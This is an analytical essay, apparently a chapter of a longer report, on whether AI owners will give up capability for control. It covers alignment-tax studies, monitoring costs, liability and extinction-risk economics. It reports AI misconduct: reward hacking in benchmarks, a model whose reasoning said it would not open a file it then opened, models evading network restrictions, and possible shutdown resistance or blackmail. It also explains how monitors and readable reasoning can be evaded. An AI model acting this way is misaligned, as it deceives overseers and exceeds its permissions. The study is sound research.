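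The line between giving AI a task and letting it govern is not always clear. A city might let AI set its bus timetables, then the transport budget, and then the taxes that pay for it. Each step looks like a task, but by the end the AI is doing much of the council's job. A useful test is whether people could reverse the decision and would know enough to want to. A parliament that regretted allowing self-driving cars could ban them. It would find it much harder to undo the work of an AI system that had designed several generations of its successors, even though writing software sounds like an ordinary task.

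Amodei treats that case as special too. He wrote that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. But he did not say where the limit should be, and Claude already does some of this work. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude speeds up development of the next, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

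Mowshowitz thinks that no leading company has a real alternative to handing over control. In his view, most of their leaders know that the public does not want a handover, but they talk about democracy and hope to work something out later with wiser AI systems. The only other plan he considers at least as good is not building superintelligent AI at all. If he is right, the quarrel between Amodei and his rivals has little bearing on what their companies will do.

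### People who welcome AI successors

A smaller group would welcome the kind of handover that Amodei rejects. Its best-known member is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward that is used for many AI agents. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them rather than resist it.

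In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable. He said that humanity has no single government or shared view that could stop it, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will tend to gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people could think of their machine successors as offspring and take pride in them, but said people could also choose to see them as a threat.

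Even if all of this is true, it shows only that succession will happen, and people often resist things that are likely. The comparison with children also assumes that the machines would deserve to inherit, for example because they have experiences that matter morally or care about some of the same things people do. If people decided to approve of whoever ended up in charge, they would have no grounds to object to any takeover, including one by a human dictator.

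Owners who agree with Sutton face a further difficulty. His first premise is that nobody can speak for all of humanity. If that is true, a handful of founders and investors have no authority to give away humanity's future, even if they own the machines and have good intentions.

There is little evidence that many owners want to hand control to AI. Elon Musk has said for years that superintelligent AI would leave people "like pet Labradors", but he means it as a warning and has backed brain implants to help people keep up. Ball told Axios that it is extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, but that only some of them think it is good. Still, a few supporters could be enough for a willing handover at a company whose votes are as concentrated as Meta's or Anthropic's.

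## How much capability does control cost?

Every owner would choose control if it didn't reduce capability. The argument from competition holds only if control reduces capability a lot, while the argument from self-interest is strongest if the reduction is small or control improves the product.

Controlling an AI system can require more computing and money, worsen its performance, or delay its work. Owners can sometimes trade one of these burdens for another. If monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed for a six-month research project, the project takes 7.2 months on the same computers, but a company that rents 20% more computers can still finish in six. Lost performance is harder to recover, because extra computers may not help a model that safety training has made worse at algebra.

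### A small model that people preferred

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained to predict text and often failed to do what people asked. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI tuned it. People wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked the model's own answers, and OpenAI then trained the model to give the kind of answers they preferred. The resulting InstructGPT models had the same architecture as GPT-3 but followed explicit instructions more reliably.

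OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a tuned model, InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. By this measure, tuning improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did. Tuning the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

The tuned models scored lower on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed most of this decline by mixing some of the original text-prediction training into the tuning. Tuning therefore made the models more useful to a customer who wanted them to follow instructions, but slightly less useful to one who only wanted translations.

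Later researchers found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison of several remedies. Merging models, for example by averaging the parameters of the tuned and untuned versions, worked best but still left a slight loss.

### Better at maths, worse at following instructions

By 2025, developers were training reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models still follow instructions. They took 420 maths questions, from primary-school to competition level, and added rules that a program could check, such as answering only in Chinese, using no commas or ending with a particular phrase. Qwen3-14B, the most obedient of the 23 open models tested, followed all the rules on only 50.71% of the questions.

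Fu and colleagues also trained some models themselves, so they could compare each model with its earlier self. The results for Qwen-2.5-7B were:

| Training | Followed every rule | Average maths score |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning training | 15.95% | 13.59% |
| Copying a stronger model's solutions, then rewards for correct answers | 7.62% | 32.82% |
| Rewards for correct answers only | 10.48% | 28.39% |
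| Rewards for correct answers, plus a small one for marking off the reasoning from the answer | 14.52% | 24.80% |

The second method more than doubled the maths score and halved obedience. The last method achieved over half of that gain in maths with little loss of obedience, and on a smaller model it improved both maths and obedience. Some of the loss of obedience therefore came from how Fu and colleagues trained the models, and a developer could avoid it.

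An owner can also trade capability for control after training. When Fu and colleagues repeated the rules at the end of Qwen3-32B's reasoning, the model followed them 59.29% of the time, up from 43.81%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. The original rules may have been too far back to influence the answer, and the reminder interrupted the maths.

Across the 23 models, however, the most obedient, Qwen3-14B, came within about a point of the best maths score, while the least obedient was also among the weakest at maths. A developer with better data and methods can make a model that is both more obedient and better at maths, but may still have to choose between the two when training it further.

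Ignoring a rule about commas is far from escaping human control, and the models were fairly small. The experiment is still a good example of Holmström and Milgrom's point about rewarding only what is easy to measure.

Models are even worse at following instructions about their own reasoning, such as which language to think in or how long to think. In *ReasonIF* (2025), every open model tested complied in fewer than 25% of cases, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. This makes models harder to direct but might also make them easier to monitor, since a model that cannot change its reasoning on request may have trouble disguising it.

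### Teaching a model to refuse

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effects of training a reasoning model to refuse harmful questions. They trained an open model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusals. One set, DirectRefusal, had a short, fixed line of reasoning before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, had long reasoning. They then asked the model 1,000 new harmful questions and gave it three maths and science tests.

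| Version of the model | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated the model's harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. The model probably learned to reason less about everything from 1,000 examples that contained very little reasoning. Training with SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. Each kind of training took no more than 15 minutes on eight processors, so the loss of performance was almost the only drawback.

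The individual scores are rough. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so a fall from 40% to 13% means eight fewer correct answers. The drop in scores also varied a lot between models. With SafeChain, a model called DeepSeek32B lost only one point on a science test, while LIMO32B lost eight and gave slightly more harmful answers than before.

Researchers have since looked for ways to make models safer with less loss of capability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that leaves the parameters most important for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes teaching a model to reason about safety, then choosing training examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewarding answers that can be checked automatically.

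*SAVeR²* also formally defines the safety tax. If *J*₀ is a model's reasoning performance before safety training and *J* is its performance afterwards, the tax is *J*₀ − *J* when performance falls and zero otherwise. A study that reported only the tax would therefore miss any improvement in reasoning from safety training.

Better reasoning can also make a model safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), by researchers at Huawei, compared 32 models and found that the three most resistant to harmful requests were all reasoning models. A model that reasons before answering has a chance to identify a request it should refuse. The large losses that Huang and colleagues found are therefore better evidence about quick safety training added at the end than about reasoning models in general.

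### Computing and delay

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the best public figure for how much computing monitoring requires. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters.

Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorised access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

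Monitoring costs less when cheap detectors screen every run and the owner fully investigates only the runs they flag. Suppose the detectors add 5% to the cost of running a model, and a full investigation costs as much as the run it examines. Investigating every run would more than double the total cost. If the detectors flag 15% of runs, monitoring adds 20%, but the owner relies on the detectors alone to catch problems in the other 85%.

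The 20% estimate applies only to the inference being monitored, not to OpenAI's whole budget. The system covers reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as one called Sol use tools, and all tool use by the more capable Astra. If that were half of a company's inference, monitoring would increase its total inference compute by 10%. A spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Monitoring costs money but does not make the model less capable.

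OpenAI said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", in addition to a two-week pause in some training. It gave no figure for the delays. Many Astra workloads had yet to move to more secure systems when OpenAI published the estimate.

Delay could easily cost more than monitoring. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion a month more than the old one. Each week's delay would then postpone about $460 million of revenue. If customers wait, the company mostly loses the use of that money for a week, but if they sign long contracts with a rival, it may lose much of the revenue for good. Unlike the cost of running a monitor, the cost of delay therefore depends heavily on how close the competition is.

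### What readable reasoning costs

Some monitoring depends on people or other AI systems reading a model's written reasoning. According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), this requires that whenever a model needs to reason to do something harmful, the incriminating reasoning appears in the text in a form the monitor can understand. The text must therefore be legible and cover the reasoning that led to the answer.

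Written reasoning is slow because a model produces it one token at a time. Developers can save time by letting the model reason in its internal numbers instead, a method called latent reasoning. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommendation system that replaced about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning with 10 latent ones. This cut the cost of inference by 71.1%, and the recommendations were of comparable quality. For that system, inference with readable reasoning costs about three and a half times as much as inference with latent reasoning, a far bigger increase than OpenAI's 20% for monitoring.

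*OneLatent* (2026) reports output more than 80 times shorter on two logic tests, with less benefit in arithmetic, and acknowledges that hidden reasoning is harder to interpret. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had warned that designs that use hidden reasoning would let people see less of how a model reasons, even if nobody trained it to hide anything.

A general-purpose agent might save much less than a recommendation system, which has a narrow job. Owners may also be able to benefit from hidden reasoning without giving up written reasoning. In *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a coding model that used both improved more than the separate gains from each would suggest. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that hidden reasoning works well only if it can be decoded. If that holds for larger models, owners could translate hidden reasoning into text, but they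 would have to trust the translation.

Keeping reasoning readable also limits how developers can train a model. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training only for correct answers lowered a model's legibility score by 2.1 points, while training it to rely on its stated reasoning raised the score by 1.5. Developers must also avoid punishing a model for admitting bad plans in its reasoning, since it may learn to leave them out, as Google's accidental penalty showed.

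A model's reasoning can be readable and still mislead a monitor that sees nothing else. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a protein-design task meant to assess the model's own ability. After seven failed designs, the model found a colleague's work and wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy it, then opened the file in its next step. A monitor that also saw the model's actions would have caught this, but the reasoning alone would have suggested that the model had left the file unopened.

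In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that reading the reasoning of OpenAI's models is of little use in the cases that matter most, or soon will be. He thinks that for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions can catch some sabotage and escape attempts. If he is right about the trend, owners will have less and less reason to give up capability to keep that reasoning readable.

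### Why the best models cheat least

Recent tests of cheating suggest that the most capable models are not the worst behaved, which they should be if more control always meant less capability. On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a public tracker with 17 safety tests. One of them measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a weakness in how its work is scored instead of doing the task properly.

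OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's public tests, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1%. Some weaker models cheated far more often, including Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan does private work for AI companies but says it funds the public tests itself and controls what it publishes.

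These results are evidence against a simple trade-off between capability and control, because OpenAI and Anthropic have made models that are both more capable and less likely to cheat than several competing models. They also suggest that capability can reduce cheating, since a model that can do a task honestly has less need for a shortcut. The same model might cheat more on tasks that are difficult for it.

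Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model appears to finish 90 tasks out of 100 but has faked ten of them. If training stops the faking, its score falls to 80. The customer has lost nothing, because the fake results were worthless, but someone comparing the scores carelessly would count the drop as ten points of alignment tax.

Comparing companies cannot show how much capability any one of them gives up for control. Suppose company A's model finishes 95 tasks and cheats in 1% of runs, while company B's finishes 70 and cheats in 50%. A's model is better on both measures, but A might have rejected a version that finished 97 tasks and cheated in 5% of runs, giving up two finished tasks for better control. Comparing A with B would not reveal this, because the companies also differ in money, data, staff and training methods. It would take two versions of A's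 model that differed only in how much control A had tried to build in.

The results also depend on the test. CheatBench covers ten kinds of work, including proving unsolved conjectures and locating photographs, and most of its tasks contain a planted clue that leads to something like an answer key. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score on this test too, at 11%, but GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of Gray Swan's best performer, scored 47%. Astra never cheated on software engineering but always cheated on tedious calculations.

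The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. When Phan and colleagues switched Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 from Meta's own agent software to a general-purpose alternative, its average cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. This difference within a single model is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's test.

On matched tasks, newer models cheated more than the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found more of the planted clues and used them more often when they found them. More capable agents explored more thoroughly, which gave them more opportunities to cheat. On Gray Swan's tasks, however, the best current models cheat less than their weaker rivals.

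A low score might also mean that a model knew it was being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra may have. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated at least as often in runs where they said they suspected a test, but an agent may have suspicions it doesn't mention. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

Even a 0.8% cheating rate may be too high for an agent with many chances to cheat. With 1,000 chances a day, it would cheat about eight times, and an agent with a 4.1% rate would cheat about 41 times. Most chances in ordinary work would probably be less tempting than those in a test, so the real numbers could be much lower.

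### Removing an ability is different from keeping control

The Chinese company Moonshot has published a comparison that can show a trade-off between control and capability. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, while a similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot said the model kept its general coding skills and still outperformed its predecessor at hacking.

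The 9.5 points are a real loss of capability, including for people who test their own software for weaknesses. But Moonshot mainly gained protection against misuse, in which a person uses an obedient model to do harm. This is different from control, because a model can be excellent at hacking and still be entirely under its owner's control, while a harmless model can ignore everything it is told.

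Moonshot limited one dangerous ability in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model remained easy to hijack. In Gray Swan's tests of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against it 64.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Moonshot also gave up much of its control over the model by publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run and modify it. The company can no longer reliably monitor how people use their copies, update the safeguards on those copies or withdraw them.

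Limiting misuse helps with control in some cases, since an agent that is worse at breaking into computers is easier to contain if it misbehaves. But the capability lost by limiting misuse is a poor guide to the capability lost by keeping control. DirectRefusal, for example, made a model refuse its users' harmful questions but lowered its accuracy by 30.9 points. That figure is little help in estimating how much capability an owner would have to give up to stop an agent from deleting files.

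### When control pays for itself

Control makes a product more valuable when customers would otherwise have to check its work or repair the damage themselves. InstructGPT was more useful because people spent less effort getting it to do what they meant. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, similarly says that companies running open models on their own computers want to know that a model "has reasonable alignment built in" (quoted in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*).

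Owners can gain some control while giving up almost nothing. In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" or an instruction to work independently often reduced cheating substantially, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that such instructions can sometimes work well against cheating. A business that relies on them still has to check whether they work for its own model and tasks.

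Control lowers a product's value when the owner pays for it on every task but rarely needs it. Suppose an agent uses $10 of computing per task, and a monitor adds $2 and stops the agent half the times it would overstep its limits. If the agent would overstep in 5% of tasks, the monitor prevents one overstep in every 40 tasks, at a cost of $80. The monitor is worth having if the average overstep would cost the owner more than $80. If better training reduces the rate to 0.8%, the monitor prevents only one overstep in every 250 tasks, at a cost of $500.

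Successful alignment training can therefore weaken the commercial case for monitoring, even if the oversteps that remain are the ones a model is best at hiding. An owner who looked only at the average cost of an overstep might switch the monitor off, but would keep it on if they expected a rare overstep to cost $10 million and would have to pay for it themselves.

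## Who pays if control is lost?

How much an owner will spend on control depends on how much of any damage they would have to pay for. If a system harms strangers who cannot recover their losses, the harm is an externality, and the owner has no financial reason to consider it. Limited liability adds to the problem, because a company can pay no more than it has. Someone who bought one Anthropic share for $83 can lose no more than $83, even if the company does $10 trillion of damage.

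Suppose a company can release one of two systems. The more capable one earns 100 and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while the more controllable one earns 80 and has a 2% chance. A disaster wipes out the earnings and costs society 1,000, of which the owner pays a share *s*. On average, the two systems are worth this much to the owner:

- More capable: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000*s* = 90 − 100*s*
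- More controllable: 0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 1,000*s* = 78.4 − 20*s*

| Share of the damage the owner pays | More capable system | More controllable system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 78.4 |
| 10% | 80 | 76.4 |
| 14.5% | 75.5 | 75.5 |
| 50% | 40 | 68.4 |
| 100% | −10 | 58.4 |

In this example, the owner picks the more capable system only when *s*, the share of the damage the owner pays for, is below about 0.145, or roughly a seventh. An owner who paid for all the damage would rather release nothing than that system.

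A company with only 100 in assets would choose the more capable system even if a court held it liable for the whole 1,000 loss, because it could never pay the 145 that would make it hesitate. Anthropic has about $230 billion in cash after its listing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). That would cover 2.3% of a $10 trillion disaster. The company's shares are worth much more than its cash, but they probably wouldn't be just after it had caused such a disaster.

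The example has a single owner. When many owners share a risk, each can also ignore how much it adds to that risk, which is one reason they build too much AI in Pinter's model.

### When the owner would die too

Limited liability cannot protect an owner from extinction. If the disaster in the example kills everyone, the owner dies too and pays no damages. If the owner's life is worth *L* to them, the more capable system is worth 90 − 0.1*L* and the controllable one is worth 78.4 − 0.02*L*. These are equal when *L* is 145. If each unit is $1 million, an owner who values staying alive at more than $145 million picks the controllable system. Many billionaires presumably do, so self-preservation can restrain an owner who faces a large risk.

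An owner's wish to survive is a much weaker deterrent against small risks than against large ones. Suppose a system would earn its owner an extra $20 million but add a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. Weighing the money against their own death, the owner would refuse only if they valued their life at more than $200 billion. For the public, the same decision means about 800,000 deaths on average, without counting anyone who would have been born later. Owners also have families and consciences, but each would bear only a small part of the total loss.

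*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should. It adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction, presumably because someone who would otherwise have waited might launch a system once doing so became somewhat safer.

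### How much risk extra income is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for faster growth. He starts from the value that an average American seems to place on a year of life, about $250,000, which is roughly six times what that person spends in a year.

Suppose AI raises people's consumption by 10% for every year they use it, but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. If people value their lives at six times their annual consumption, a year's use brings a gain of 10% of annual consumption and an expected loss of 6%, so the AI is worth starting. If the risk is 2% a year, the expected loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, and people should shut the AI down at once.

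When a society should stop using the AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more income. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, Jones finds that a society with a γ of 1 should use the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption would have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is up 57% and the total risk is 4%.

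In a second model, people face all of the risk at the moment they adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. "Unlimited income" means that AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately, and in the last two columns AI also raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited income | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited income and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
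| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited income justifies only a small risk, because more money can add little to the value of life. On the model's scale, death is worth 0, an average American's life today is worth 6 a year, and no amount of money can raise that above 7. If incomes would otherwise stay the same, going from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of at most one in seven. But after Jones discounts the future, ordinary growth would deliver half of that improvement anyway, so the limit falls to one in fourteen.

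Jones points out that rich people should therefore be more careful than everyone else. With a γ of 2, his formulas imply that someone who spends ten times the average should accept a risk of only about 0.7% in return for unlimited income. Each of Anthropic's founders has a paper fortune of more than $20 billion, so AI can hardly improve what they can buy. If they wanted only money to spend, they would be among the most cautious people in the world.

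Jones calls his annual risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up". His model leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, and it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree and want limits lower than his.

### Age and the hope of a longer life

Longer life raises the acceptable risk so much in Jones's table because extra years, unlike extra money, do not lose value as a person gets more of them. A billionaire cannot buy an extra century of life today, so wealth does not weaken the motive of an owner who expects AI to provide one.

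Bostrom (2026) takes this motive further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He considers only people alive today and compares AI to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. They could then expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone would raise life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

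The 97% figure is easy to misread because it is based on average life expectancy. At a risk of 96%, the average would rise from 40 years to 56, even though everyone would die immediately in 24 cases out of 25. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and notes that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately. His later models, which allow for this reluctance and for safety research that makes waiting worthwhile, usually favour a delay of no more than a few years.

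Age matters most in deciding when to launch. Suppose waiting a year would cut the risk of disaster from 10% to 7%. For a 40-year-old with a 0.2% chance of dying during that year, waiting raises the chance of reaching the new era from 90% to about 93%. For an 85-year-old with a 10% chance of dying, it lowers that chance from 90% to about 84%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable. An ageing founder who controlled a company could impose that preference on younger generations, though founders may not want to if they love their own grandchildren.

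Bostrom suggests that developers should often reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because safety researchers learn fastest when they can study the real system. That is the most expensive time for an owner to pause, because the company has already paid for the system and can see what it is worth, while rivals may be months behind.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A more basic objection is that the paper leaves out future generations. In Jones's model, if people care about the distant future almost as much as the present, no extinction risk is worth taking for income alone. But if AI also lengthens lives, the highest extinction risk worth taking rises above 90%, because future people would benefit from longer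 lives too.

Both papers analyze what would be good for people in general, and assume that everyone shares the benefits. An owner also gets profits, influence and perhaps glory, all of which Bostrom mentions as private reasons to hurry. These would lead an owner to accept more risk than is best for society in either model.

### The odds that insiders give

Some of the people building AI have publicly estimated the chance of disaster. Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025. Earlier that year, Elon Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. Sam Altman has been less willing to give a number, but he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

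Their employees have become blunter. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a leading scientist at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a more than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, as Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reported. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, had just resigned over similar fears. *How do you price the end of the world?* (Hoffman and Goswami, 2026) quotes an Anthropic researcher who quit that week and warned that the leading companies are "gambling with our lives". Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn [his] equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival.

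These numbers are opinions, and they measure different things. Amodei's "really badly" could include outcomes that people survive, and Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years. Nobody has a record of past extinctions to check them against. People who post alarming figures may be unusually worried, and a company can benefit when its product sounds powerful.

Taken at face value, a 10% risk is about twice the acceptable risk in Jones's model if AI brings only rapid growth and γ is 2, but well below the 29% that is acceptable if AI also doubles lifespans. Someone who believed both Hubinger's odds and the most hopeful medical forecasts could therefore work on AI without contradiction. An owner might also think that the risk would be much the same if one company stopped, in which case only the change in risk from that company's decision counts. Thomas's remark is about such a change, and suggests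 that at least one shareholder counts other people's lives as well as his own, though nobody has actually offered him the trade.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

US law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose what could go wrong. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to these risks. SpaceX, which also develops AI, used 38 pages for its listing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

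Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Its models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If Claude helps to build its own successors, it could pass on flaws that would be hard to find or repair. Anthropic's prospectus discloses that models have already got around network restrictions and given themselves unauthorised permissions, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

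A prospectus covers harm to other people only to the extent that it could also hurt the company. In its filing, Anthropic says that if its models improve too quickly for adequate safeguards, this could lead to safety incidents, new regulation or damage to its reputation, any of which "could adversely affect our business". Anthropic worries about a serious accident at another company for the same reason. Trying to keep control also carries a business risk. The filing warns investors that extra safety testing could affect Anthropic's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

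Lawyers write the warnings in such filings partly to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits, so 93 pages of them are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, thinks the filing understates the danger, since it mentions existential risk only briefly and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

### How investors priced the shares

Investors wanted the shares despite the warnings. Orders came to about six times the number of shares available, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), and The Irish Times reported that around half of the institutions that applied received no shares. The shares closed their first day 23% above $79, the research firm PitchBook's estimate of their value.

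Analysts focused on ordinary business questions. Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* reported that Goldman Sachs had modelled Anthropic's revenue and expected the company to take until 2030 to generate positive free cash flow over a full year.

The share prices of AI companies don't show that investors think extinction is unlikely. Suppose a share will be worth $100 in ten years unless AI kills everyone first, which has a 10% chance of happening. An investor who keeps the money in a bank or buys gold faces the same risk. Nobody therefore has a reason to prefer gold to the share, so the risk hardly affects the share's price. By contrast, a 10% chance that Anthropic alone goes bankrupt would reduce its share price by roughly a tenth. Fear of extinction might raise interest rates instead, because people who expect to die soon have less reason to save.

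The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic* adds that the shares might also become worthless if AI goes extremely well, since Amodei himself has written that today's economic arrangements may then stop making sense. If so, the share price mainly reflects outcomes between these extremes, where AI is profitable and the world stays recognisable.

Anthropic's stock fell 8.5% on its second day. Business Standard's *Anthropic stock slides 8.5%, but is its AI risk warning the reason?* argues that the warning about AI's risk to humanity does the company no harm, and may even help by making the listing more interesting. The warning had been public for almost four weeks by then, so it is unlikely to have caused the fall. The Week's *Anthropic* reports that the shares were below their offer price within days, while investors were worried about the whole AI sector.

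Share prices can therefore give an owner an incentive to prevent accidents that the company's shareholders would survive, but almost no incentive to prevent the worst accident, which they would not survive.

### What insurers will not cover

Insurance could make owners count other people's losses, because an insurer that had to pay for disasters would charge more to cover a badly controlled system. In the earlier example, a fair premium for full cover would be 100 for the more capable system and 20 for the more controllable one, so the owner would choose the controllable one. If insurers could pay only 100 of the 1,000, fair premiums would be 10 and 2, and the owner would go back to the more capable system.

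Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes a further warning that Anthropic may be unable to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller AI risks. Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI with regulators in 49 US states. The exclusions apply to commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for a business that injures someone or damages property. Few had reached customers' policies, but older exclusions for cyberattacks or professional services may also rule out many AI claims.

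Specialised AI insurance policies also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, which would be little help if an agent did something outside that purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain. Anthropic admits that developers cannot fully control any given output of their models, so such a policy might exclude most of the systems that businesses want to insure.

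The market for AI insurance may improve. Insurers once had little idea how to price cyberattacks, and The National Law Review expects AI insurance to develop similarly. But insurers learned to price cyberattacks from thousands of separate losses. They could not learn from a loss of AI control large enough to bankrupt them, although ordinary mistakes by AI agents will provide plenty of data.

### What the law makes developers pay

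In the United States, people harmed by an AI system mostly have to rely on negligence law. They must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their injury. Both are difficult to prove when even the developer cannot explain what the model did. A company that followed its industry's usual practice also has a fairly good defence.

Product liability would help victims because they can often win by showing that a product was defective, without proving that anyone was careless. US courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such a claim to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, but the case ended in a settlement. A revised European directive that applies from 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. Under it, consumers can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost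 personal data, but not for purely financial losses.

Developers also take on liability by contract. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Anthropic's prospectus discloses unlimited indemnities, which are promises to cover certain losses for others. These promises can protect a customer, but people who have no contract with the developer cannot enforce them.

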